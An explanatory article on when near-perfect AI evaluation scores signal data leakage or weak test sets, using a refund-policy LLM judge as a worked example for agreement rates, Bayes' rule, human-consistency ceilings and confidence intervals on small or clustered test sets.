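# Near-Perfect Scores in AI Product Evaluation: Checking for Data Leakage and Weak Test Sets

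## What an evaluation score of an AI product measures

A product evaluation is a repeatable test of whether an AI product does what its makers want. The team behind the product collects example cases, runs the product on them, grades the results and reports a score, usually a percentage. Many teams use a second language model to do the grading, and they then have to test that model too. A score between 95 and 100 percent may mean that the product, or the model that grades it, is that good. It can also mean that answers leaked into the system before the test, or that the test was too small or too easy to expose faults.

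In *AI Evals*, an FAQ that grew out of their course for engineers and product managers, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (2026) distinguish product evaluations, which test one product on its own job, from benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. Most AI scores in the news come from benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, which poses graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line work. These scores help a team choose a model to start from, but the team can learn little from them about its own product, which also includes prompts, retrieved documents, tools and ordinary application code. Any of these parts, or the model itself, can be at fault.

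Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its evaluation might check whether the agent picked the correct order and waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. No public benchmark can check either point, because none has access to the shop's order system. However, outside readers look for faults in a public benchmark, while usually only the team that wrote a product evaluation does so.

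### Test cases, traces and graders

A test case is one input or recorded conversation, plus whatever a grader needs to score the result. For a simple product, that may be a question and its correct answer. Agents, which call tools and act over many steps, need more. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, calls for defined inputs and explicit success criteria. It also suggests checking that two experts who apply the criteria separately reach the same verdict. Because a model's output varies from run to run, Anthropic's engineers run each case several times.

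A trace is the complete record of a run, including every message, tool call and retrieved document from the user's first request to the final response. A grader often needs more than the last message. For example, a travel agent built on a language model can send a customer a message confirming a flight when the database holds no reservation, so Anthropic treats the state of the database after the run as something to grade separately.

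Code, people and language models can all grade an AI product's output. Code compares the output with an expected string, inspects the arguments of a tool call or queries a database. It is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it may fail a correct answer in an unexpected form. Grading by a person who knows the field is the standard for the other methods, but it is slow and expensive. A judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output, in this report as pass or fail. It can grade large amounts of free text, but it costs more than code, its grades can vary between runs, and a team has to calibrate it against people before relying on it.

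One test case can need several graders. Anthropic gives the example of a test in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit of 100, processed it, and resolved the ticket. A judge reads the same conversation to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained things clearly, and based its reply on the policy it looked up.

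The score depends heavily on how a team combines such checks. Husain and Shankar suggest counting a case as a pass only if it passes every check. If ten independent checks each pass 98 percent of cases, about 82 percent of cases pass all ten.

### A judge for forbidden refunds

Suppose a shop's support assistant sometimes promises refunds that the shop's policy forbids. Code would struggle to catch these promises because they can be worded in many ways, and whether a refund is allowed depends on the details of each purchase. The team therefore uses a language model as a judge. They give it the refund policy and one conversation, and instruct it to return "fail" if the assistant promised a forbidden refund and "pass" otherwise.

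To test the judge, someone who knows the policy well labels 50 recorded conversations. The judge then grades the same 50.

| | Judge says fail | Judge says pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says fail | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Expert says pass | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 4 | 46 | 50 |

The judge catches four of the five forbidden promises and raises no false alarms. It agrees with the expert on 49 of 50 conversations, or 98 percent.

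### Pass rate and alignment score

That 98 percent is an alignment score, which is the share of cases on which the judge gives the same verdict as a human expert. The term is common in evaluation tools, and LangChain, which makes the testing software LangSmith, defines it the same way in its documentation. The score is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values. The pass rate is the share of test cases on which the product's output passes.

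Pass rate and alignment score are easy to confuse because the same evaluation reports both as percentages. A pass rate of 98 percent would mean that the grader found no forbidden refund promise in 49 of 50 conversations. An alignment score of 98 percent means that the judge and the expert gave the same verdict on 49 of 50 conversations, whether that verdict was pass or fail. The shop's 98 percent is an alignment score. By the expert's labels, its assistant made a forbidden promise in five of the 50 conversations, so its pass rate is 90 percent.

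The assistant could be far worse without changing the alignment score. If 30 of the 50 conversations contained forbidden promises, and the judge caught 29 of them without a false alarm, the team would again report 98 percent. A manager who hears only that "the evals are at 98" cannot tell whether the number measures how well the assistant serves customers or how accurately the judge detects bad service.

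### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The alignment score also combines two abilities that a judge needs, failing bad outputs and passing good ones, into one number. The catch rate is the share of human-marked failures that the judge also fails, which for the shop is 4 of 5, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-marked passes that the judge wrongly fails, here 0 of 45.

A different judge might catch all five forbidden promises and wrongly fail one good conversation. Its alignment score would be 98 percent too, but a shop that loses money on every forbidden refund would much prefer this judge. A program that answered "pass" to every conversation without reading it would match the expert on 45 of 50, giving it an alignment score of 90 percent and a catch rate of zero. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, part of Google's documentation for web developers, uses the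 same arithmetic to warn that raw agreement can be misleading. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, the written version of a conference talk, Husain complains that he sees plain accuracy reported everywhere, even for failures that occur only 5 percent of the time.

Other names for these rates are in wide use, and they can mislead. Statisticians speak of a true positive rate and a true negative rate, and what each one measures depends on which class counts as positive. In the November 2026 text of *AI Evals*, a positive is an error. Husain and Shankar also wrote *Validate Evaluator*, a file of instructions that a coding agent can follow to check a judge. It belongs to a set that Husain and Shankar (2026) released with *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, and there a positive is a pass. The names therefore swap:

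| What it measures | Shop's judge | Name in *AI Evals* | Name in *Validate Evaluator* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the judge catches (catch rate) | 80% | true positive rate | true negative rate |
| Good outputs the judge passes (100% minus the false-alarm rate) | 100% | true negative rate | true positive rate |

The shop's judge passes every good conversation but misses a fifth of the forbidden promises. A developer who let a coding agent follow the instructions, and then looked up the terms in the FAQ, would conclude that the judge catches every forbidden promise but wrongly fails a fifth of the good conversations. The terms "catch rate" and "false-alarm rate" avoid this confusion because each one names what it counts.

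The two rates also connect the judge's quality to the product's pass rate. Once the judge replaces the expert, every failure it misses raises the measured pass rate and every false alarm lowers it. The shop's judge passed 46 conversations, so it would put the assistant at 92 percent, where the expert's labels give 90. *Validate Evaluator* includes a standard correction for this, the Rogan-Gladen formula. In terms of the two rates it reads:

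corrected pass rate = (measured pass rate + catch rate − 1) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the shop this gives (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 − 0) = 0.90. The result has to match the expert's figure here, because both rates come from the same 50 conversations. The formula is useful for new conversations that nobody has labelled. In Husain and Shankar's example, a judge with a catch rate of 88 percent and a false-alarm rate of 8 percent passes 400 of 500 new traces. The correction raises the pass rate from 80 to 85 percent, because that judge's false alarms outnumber its misses. The formula is unreliable when the two rates are nearly equal, because such a judge fails good and bad outputs about equally often and its verdicts carry almost no information about the product.

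### Training, development and test sets

A judge's prompt seldom works at the first attempt. The team reads the cases where the judge and the expert disagree, then rewords the instructions, adds an example or tries another model. A labelled case that was used to shape the prompt can no longer give independent evidence of the prompt's quality. Husain and Shankar therefore split the labelled cases into three sets before the work begins, with the smallest share going to the training set.

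The training set supplies few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed in a prompt to show the model what the team wants. The term "training set" comes from older machine learning, where training cases adjust the model itself, but a team building a judge usually changes only the prompt's text. *Validate Evaluator* limits this set to clear-cut passes and failures.

The team uses the development set repeatedly. It runs the judge on these cases, studies the disagreements, revises the prompt and runs the judge again, but never copies the cases into the prompt. The team doesn't look at the test set until it has stopped making changes. Then it runs the judge on the test set once and reports that result.

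The team needs a third set even when the development cases never enter the prompt, because each time it keeps a wording that scored better on the development set, a little information about those cases passes into the judge. After enough rounds, the prompt may fit those cases closely and do worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. The rule of keeping a separate test set is much older than judges built on language models. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for academic researchers, tells readers to set test data aside at the start and use it once, on a single finished model. Lones also advises against looking closely at the test data early on, because a researcher who notices a pattern there may unintentionally build it into the model.

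The meaning of the shop's 98 percent therefore depends on how the team had already used the 50 conversations. If they had been few-shot examples, the judge's prompt would have contained the expert's verdicts, and the score would be almost no evidence of how the judge handles new conversations. A score on the development set tends to be too high. The score is a fair estimate of how the judge will do on similar conversations only if the test cases influenced no decisions, which the team believes is true of its 50. The same applies to the assistant's pass rate if the team has been adjusting the assistant's prompt on the test conversations.

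### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when the system under test gets information about the test cases or their answers in a way that it couldn't in real use. For example, it is leakage if a judge's prompt contains the expert's verdict on a test conversation, because nobody will have labelled new conversations before the judge sees them. It is not leakage if an assistant looks up the refund policy during a test, because it can also do so when real customers write in.

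The idea of leakage comes from data mining, the search for predictive patterns in large collections of records. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives a deliberately trivial example, a model that predicts who is sick from the number of sick days they have taken. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman, 2012; conference version 2011) treats the subject more generally and defines leakage as introducing information about the target of a prediction that a model should not legitimately have. It also reports that earlier literature had left the problem largely unexplored, although practitioners already ranked it among their worst mistakes.

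The classic case is the KDD Cup 2008, a contest in detecting breast cancer from X-ray images, where patients' identification numbers predicted the disease. Of the patients with numbers below 20,000, 36 percent had cancer, compared with 1 and 1.7 percent in the two higher ranges. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) spotted the pattern and won the contest. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, they suspected that the organisers had merged records from different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had combined different time periods to get more cancer cases. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so using it raised scores there, but it would be useless to a radiologist with a new patient.

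A separate test set did not protect against the leak, because the leak was in both the training and test data. Deleting the identification numbers would not have been enough either. Perlich and colleagues showed that the image measurements alone partly revealed which group a patient belonged to, and they concluded that every entrant's score was probably too high.

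## When a near-perfect score should prompt an investigation

According to *AI Evals*, a team that passes 100 percent of its evaluations is probably not challenging its system enough, and a 70 percent pass rate may come from a more meaningful test. Willison (2025) recommended an early version of the FAQ in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* and singled out this tip as "useful and surprising".

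A team can learn more when its product passes 70 of 100 cases than when it passes all 100, because it has 30 failures to read and can see whether a better prompt raises the score. A perfect score leaves no failures to read and no room to show improvement. Husain and Shankar apply the same reasoning to old tests. If everything in a set keeps passing, they would run it less often or retire it, and they would drop expensive checks such as judges sooner than cheap ones.

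Seventy percent would be a poor target, though, because a team could reach it by adding cases with wrong answers. Husain and Shankar also warn that the FAQ offers sharp opinions, not universal truths. The score's meaning also depends on where the cases came from. If the shop collected its hardest refund conversations, an assistant that handles 70 percent of them may do very well in ordinary traffic. If it drew the conversations at random, the same score means that the assistant makes a forbidden promise in three out of ten conversations, and the shop should take it offline.

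The advice is also about pass rates, whereas the shop's 98 percent is an alignment score. Nobody wants an alignment score of 70 percent, which would mean the judge disagrees with the expert on 30 conversations in 100. But a very high alignment score can still be suspect, because on many tasks experts agree less often than that with each other, or even with themselves.

### Tests that ought to pass

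Anthropic's engineers distinguish capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it used to do, so its pass rate should be close to 100 percent, and a drop means that something has broken. Tasks that the agent has mastered can move from the capability suite to the regression suite.

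Regression tests can also come from old failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a lesson on tests that run automatically when software changes, tells teams to write an evaluation for every production incident and keep it in the suite. If the shop's assistant once promised a refund on a final-sale item, and the team fixed the fault, that conversation becomes a test case. A score of 70 percent on a suite of such cases would mean that nearly a third of the old faults had returned.

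The two positions are closer than their figures of 70 and 100 percent make them look. Anthropic's engineers agree that a suite at 100 percent gives no signal for improvement. Husain and Shankar agree that evaluations can catch problems that return after a fix, but they object to paying for a test that never fails. A team might therefore run its cheap code checks after every change and use its judges only for major releases.

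A regression suite that scores 100 percent is useful only if it can fail. In *Eval Theatre*, a blog essay for product managers, Steve (2026) describes suites whose dashboards are always green and that have never caught anything. Steve suggests putting a fixed bug back into a separate copy of the code and running the suite. If the score doesn't change, the suite doesn't protect against that bug.

### Hard tests that models have mastered

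Strong models also earn near-perfect scores on tests that were very hard when they came out. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, often spending weeks of research on a single problem. When it opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6 percent for its GPT-6 Astra model in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

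OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. These facts make it easier to suspect a leak from those two scores alone, but the scores in between make one less likely. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 83.0 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1, from its competitor Anthropic, had reached 87.8 percent.

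Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also looks for an effect of OpenAI's access, by comparing results on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see with results on those Epoch had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model, solved 25 percent of the visible problems and 55 percent of the hidden ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have favored the visible problems instead. There is also some evidence on GPT-6 Astra itself. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

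The same announcement includes a perfect score that OpenAI did investigate. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The vulnerabilities were old enough that the model might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0 percent. The lower score shows that the 100 percent was a poor guide to how the model would do on new vulnerabilities. It doesn't prove that the old answers had leaked, since the new cases may be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

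### How the expected score changes the suspicion

A high score is more suspicious when it would be unlikely without a leak. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relationship.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 evaluations have a leak, and 80 percent of the leaky ones score 95 or more, giving 80 high scores. If the task is so hard that only 5 percent of the 900 clean evaluations score that high, they add another 45. A team with one of these 125 high scores has a 64 percent chance (80 ÷ 125) of having a leak.

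Now suppose the task is easier, or the model stronger, so that a clean system scores that high 60 percent of the time. The clean evaluations then produce 540 high scores, and the chance of a leak is 80 ÷ 620, or 13 percent, even though the score and the initial suspicion are the same as before.

| Chance of a leak before the run | Chance of a leak after a score of 95 or more, if 5% of clean systems score that high | The same, if 60% do |
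|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 13% |
| 30% | 87% | 36% |

A team has to guess these inputs, so the results are rough. The guess about how often a leaky evaluation scores high matters least. Changing it from 80 to 50 percent only lowers the result from 64 to 53 percent. The chance of a high score from a clean system matters much more, and a team can often estimate it from earlier runs. If the shop's judge got 94 percent of the development set right, and the test conversations are similar, it has a 19 percent chance of getting at least 49 of 50 right without any leak. If it got only 80 percent right, the chance is about 1 in 5,000, and the team should look for a fault in the test unless it has greatly improved the judge since then.

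A score should be compared with the score expected for the same setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard test software, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In software that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, its best score was 99.9 percent. Compared with a forecast based on the first setup, the second score would have looked like evidence of a leak, but the increase came from the change in software.

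A score can be unimpressive even when a leak is unlikely. If a test is so easy that almost any system scores 95 percent, that score is poor evidence of either a leak or quality. The shop has a mild form of this problem, since passing every conversation without reading it scores 90 percent.

### The ceiling set by human inconsistency

Even a judge that is always right will disagree with an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the shop's expert labels the same 50 conversations again a month later, without seeing her earlier verdicts, and gives the same verdict on 46 of them, or 92 percent. For each of the other four, one of her two verdicts must be wrong.

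If her errors are independent and equally likely on every conversation, her error rate e follows from the self-agreement. Two verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.92, which gives an error rate of about 4 percent. A faultless judge would then agree with her labels about 96 percent of the time, and disagree wherever she had slipped. In general:

agreement expected of a faultless judge = (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

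This is an average, so the score on a single test can be higher. On 50 cases, a faultless judge would match all of her labels 12 percent of the time and exactly 49 of them 26 percent of the time. It would reach 49 or 50 by luck in more than a third of tests, so the shop's 49 is weak evidence of a problem.

The ceiling is lower if her errors are concentrated in a few difficult conversations. Suppose that 42 of the 50 are clear and she always labels them correctly, while the other eight are so ambiguous that her verdict is a coin toss. She would still agree with herself on 92 percent of cases on average, but no judge could expect to match her labels more often than that, because it can't predict the coin tosses. Even a judge that got all 42 clear cases right would have to match at least seven of the other eight to reach 49 out of 50, which would happen in only 3.5 percent of tests. The team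 should therefore read the conversations on which her verdict changed. A score of 98 percent is much more suspicious if those conversations all depend on borderline readings of the refund policy than if the changes look like careless slips.

Errors that the expert repeats have the opposite effect. If she misreads the same clause of the policy every time, she will agree with herself perfectly. A judge whose instructions contain the same misreading can match her labels on nearly every case, even though both are wrong on the cases the misreading affects.

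Wrong answer keys limit scores in the same way. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Where the stored answer was wrong, a model could get credit only by giving that answer, so a near-perfect score on the old version would have suggested that the key had leaked. Anthropic's engineers describe a model that scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After they fixed several such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95 percent.

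### How often people and judges agree

How consistently people label depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The expert's decisions on repeated phrases, made weeks or months apart, matched 99.3 to 100 percent of the time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were, and each annotator's first and second ratings correlated at less than 0.68. That sample deliberately included texts on which the annotators had disagreed with each other, so it probably understates their usual consistency. Someone checking refunds against a written policy should be closer in consistency to the Latin expert than to the Estonian annotators, but the shop can only find out by having its expert relabel some conversations.

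More studies report agreement between different people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed 88.9 percent of the time on whether a chatbot's reply broke a given rule, and the judge agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* takes the small gap as a sign that the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. But a judge could agree with people more often than that, because both people in a pair make errors. If they make errors independently and at the same rate, the formula above also applies to them, and a faultless judge would have agreed with them about 94 percent of the time.

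A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In a test for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 58 percent of the time, while the judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time. Given that level of human agreement, the formula predicts that a faultless judge would agree with individual experts 70 percent of the time. The test had only ten pairs of reports, so the judge's closeness to that figure may be luck.

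The formula fails when people apply different standards. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports 66 percent agreement on whether a text expressed stigma. In one round, a new annotator found stigma in 67 percent of the items, while the two experienced annotators found it in 30 and 25 percent. The annotators were using different definitions of stigma rather than making random errors. A judge that scored 98 percent against labels pooled from all three would warrant investigation.

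Recent judges do well on clearer tasks, though their agreement with people is still below 98 percent. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges matched the combined labels of five experts on 89 percent of cases for one question and 92 percent for another. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge grading answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88.3 percent. In nearly all of the disagreements, the judge failed an answer that people had accepted. It failed about 15 percent of accepted answers, often because they were correct but not specific enough.

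The shop's figure is higher partly because 45 of its 50 conversations are passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two graders exceed the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each fails a conversation. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The shop's expert fails 10 percent of the conversations and the judge fails 8 percent, so by chance they would agree on 83.6 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or 0.88.

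That is still high. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* had a kappa of 0.71, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average of 0.80 between people across 1,994 items. The two people who graded the legal answers also reached 0.88, but they had the official answer in front of them. But the shop's kappa depends on very few failures, and would have fallen to 0.73 if the judge had missed one more forbidden promise.

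### A rule for deciding when to investigate

Before a run, the team should write down the score it expects and why. If the team waits until it has seen a 98, it will easily find reasons to have expected that score. The note should include the expected range, the setup, the latest development-set score, the score of a trivial program that passes everything, and the agreement expected of a faultless judge. For a regression suite, the expected score is close to 100.

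The team should investigate in any of these cases:

- **The result beats the expected range.** Either the system is better than the team thought or something is wrong with the test, and the score alone can't settle which. The range has to allow for chance, which is considerable with 50 cases.
- **An alignment score beats the human ceiling** by more than luck would explain. The judge may have had access to the expert's labels, or it may share her mistakes.
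- **The score would decide a release**, or another step that is costly to reverse. Here the team should investigate even if it expected the result, because a 13 percent chance of a leak may be acceptable in a weekly progress report but not when customers' refunds depend on it.

A team that uses a regression suite to decide on every release doesn't need to investigate each near-perfect score. One investigation is enough until the team changes the cases or graders, or changes the product in a way that could affect them.

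Anthropic's engineers are stricter and don't take any score at face value until someone has studied the evaluation and read some of the traces. That is a sensible minimum for every new test. A team can use the rule above to decide when to go further, for example by searching the judge's prompt for test conversations.

Suppose the shop's team had expected its judge to agree with the expert on 45 to 48 of the 50 conversations, based on a development score of 94 percent. The result of 49 is one above both that range and the roughly 48 expected of a faultless judge. Luck could easily explain a difference that small, so it would justify no more than an hour of reading traces. But if the team plans to let the judge replace the expert's review of live conversations, it should investigate first.

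## How much a small test set can prove

A judge that gets all 50 test cases right might still get some of the next 50 wrong, because the test cases are only a sample. The team wants to know the true rate, which is the share the judge would get right among all the cases the sample could have come from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats public benchmark questions the same way, as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. On that assumption, a team can calculate how low the true rate could plausibly be. The calculation accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn. It can't detect leaked answers or cases that are easier than real traffic, and collecting more cases of the same kind won't fix either problem.

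### Perfect scores

If the judge's true rate of correct answers is p and its results on different cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n cases right is pⁿ. A judge with a true rate of 90 percent would get 50 out of 50 in about one test in 200, while a judge with a true rate of 97 percent would do so in more than one test in five. A perfect score on 50 cases is therefore strong evidence against a true rate of 90 percent, but hardly any evidence against 97 percent.

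By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce so good a result less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest rate that survives is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05, so:

lower bound on the true rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, all passed | Lower bound on the true rate | Rule of three (1 − 3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% | 40% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 85% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97% |
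| 300 | 99.0% | 99% |

So even a perfect score on 50 cases can't establish that a judge is right 98 percent of the time. With one mistake, the same reasoning gives a weaker lower bound of 90.9 percent.

The last column is a shortcut that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. So after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. The 1995 paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases, and the first row of the table shows how far off it can be for fewer.

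The bound is close to a worst case, so it makes a poor forecast. If the shop planned for a 6 percent error rate after its judge made no mistakes in 50 cases, it might reject a judge better than the staff it would replace. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious limits in later decisions can backfire. It recommends combining the test result with what is already known, which for the shop would include the judge's 94 percent on the development set.

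### Scores just below 100 percent

Most error bars on evaluation scores come from the normal approximation, which assumes the score follows a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate. It estimates the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of test items. The bar extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a score of 49 out of 50, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points and the bar runs from 94.1 to 101.9 percent.

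When a judge gets 49 of 50 cases right, an error bar based on the bell curve extends to 101.9 percent, which is impossible. The bell curve is symmetric, so it fits badly when a score of 98 percent leaves room for only one more correct answer but many more mistakes. The bar also passes 100 percent for scores of 47 and 48. At 50, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bar vanishes and the team appears to have measured the true rate exactly.

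Three other methods avoid both faults:

- The **Wilson interval** also uses a bell curve, but it works out the standard error separately for each candidate true rate. It keeps every rate for which the observed score is within 1.96 of that rate's own standard errors.
- The **exact interval**, also called Clopper-Pearson, calculates the probability of the result directly for each candidate rate, without a bell curve.
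- The **Bayesian interval** starts from the assumption that every true rate is equally likely, updates it with the observed passes and failures, and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the resulting probability.

| Method | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 94.1–101.9% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 89.5–99.6% | 92.9–100% |
| Exact | 89.4–99.9% | 92.9–100% |
| Bayesian | 89.6–99.5% | 93.0–99.9% |

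The lower limits for a perfect score are slightly below the 94.2 percent in the earlier table because these intervals are two-sided. They allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, while the earlier bound allows the full 5 percent at one end.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each at four sizes, from 3 to 100 cases. A 95 percent interval should contain the true rate 95 percent of the time. The normal approximation's interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time even with 100 cases, and less often on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their targets at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

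Their average is taken over all true rates, and the normal approximation does much worse near 100 percent. A judge with a true rate of 98 percent gets a perfect score in 36 percent of 50-case tests, and each time the error bar shrinks to a single wrong value, 100 percent. Over all 50-case tests of this judge, the nominal 95 percent bar contains the true rate only 64 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the Wilson interval.

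Miller recommends the normal approximation but assumes a large number of questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the method works at that size. They decline to name an exact cutoff, and argue that nobody needs one because the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. For a product team with 50 cases, one of those better methods is the right choice. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(49, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the Wilson interval.

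Small tests are also poor at showing which of two good judges is better. Suppose the shop rewords its prompt and the new judge gets all 50 conversations right. Miller advises comparing two systems case by case when both have answered the same questions, since that removes the luck of which questions came up. Here the two judges differ on only one conversation. If they were equally good, the new one would have an even chance of being right about it. The evidence is weaker still if the team tried many prompts and kept the best.

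### Ten questions about one document

All these calculations assume independent cases. Ten questions about one document usually aren't independent, because a system that misunderstands the document may get several wrong. The same is true of several conversations with one customer, or one complaint in ten different wordings. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

Miller gives a formula that widens the error bar to allow for clusters:

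clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Each s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum covers every pair of different cases in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If cases in a cluster tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the error stays about the same.

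The clustered standard error can be much larger than the ordinary one. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller analyzed Anthropic models' results on it and found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one of 0.44. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered error was only about 10 percent larger than the ordinary one, so a team can't guess the effect from the number of questions alone.

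For clusters of equal size there is a simpler version:

equivalent number of independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a test set has 50 questions, ten on each of five documents, and the correlation is 0.5, it provides about as much evidence as nine independent cases. A perfect score would then put the true rate above roughly 72 percent, instead of the 94 percent for 50 independent cases. If all ten questions on a document always passed or failed together, the team would have only five independent cases and a lower bound of 55 percent.

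A team with a perfect score has to estimate that correlation from other results or from judgement. Miller's formula doesn't help, because every case's score equals the average, so every product in the sum is zero and the error bar is again zero. On small clustered tests with imperfect scores, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals were still too narrow after Miller's correction. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate was reliable at every test size.

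Running the same cases repeatedly also creates clusters. If the shop ran its judge ten times on each conversation, it would have 500 verdicts but still only 50 conversations. Repetition averages out the randomness in the judge's answers, but not the randomness in which conversations the team picked. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that even unlimited repetition would remove only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

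*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question. It repeatedly resamples whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and measures how much the result varies. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small, so the error bars should be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Teams that don't want to write the code themselves can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes clustered standard errors.

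### The five failures behind the 98 percent

The shop most wants to know whether the judge catches forbidden refund promises. Only five of the 50 conversations contain one, so even if all 50 are independent, the test set provides much less information on this question than its size suggests. The program that passes everything scores 90 percent, which is inside the Wilson interval for the judge's score of 98 percent.

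The judge is clearly doing better than that program, though. The judge failed four conversations, all of them among the five that the expert had failed. If it had picked four at random, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 46,000. So the test shows convincingly that the judge can recognize forbidden promises, but not how many it misses.

The exact 95 percent interval for the judge's 80 percent catch rate runs from 28 to 99 percent. The less cautious Wilson and Bayesian intervals are similar, at 38 to 96 percent and 36 to 96 percent. All three include catch rates below 50 percent, so the judge could miss most failures. A judge that catches half of all failures on average would still catch at least four in 19 percent of tests of five failures.

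Even a perfect result would have proved little. If the judge had caught all five, the lower bound on its catch rate would have been 55 percent, as in the first row of the earlier table. The shop would have reported an alignment score of 100 percent for a judge that might miss nearly half of the forbidden promises.

The estimate of the false-alarm rate is more reliable because it comes from 45 conversations. None of them produced a false alarm, so the true rate is probably below 6.4 percent. A rate of 6.4 percent would still produce nearly 600 wrongly failed conversations in 10,000 if 1,000 contained forbidden promises. For the same conversations, the exact interval for the catch rate allows for between about 5 and more than 700 missed promises.

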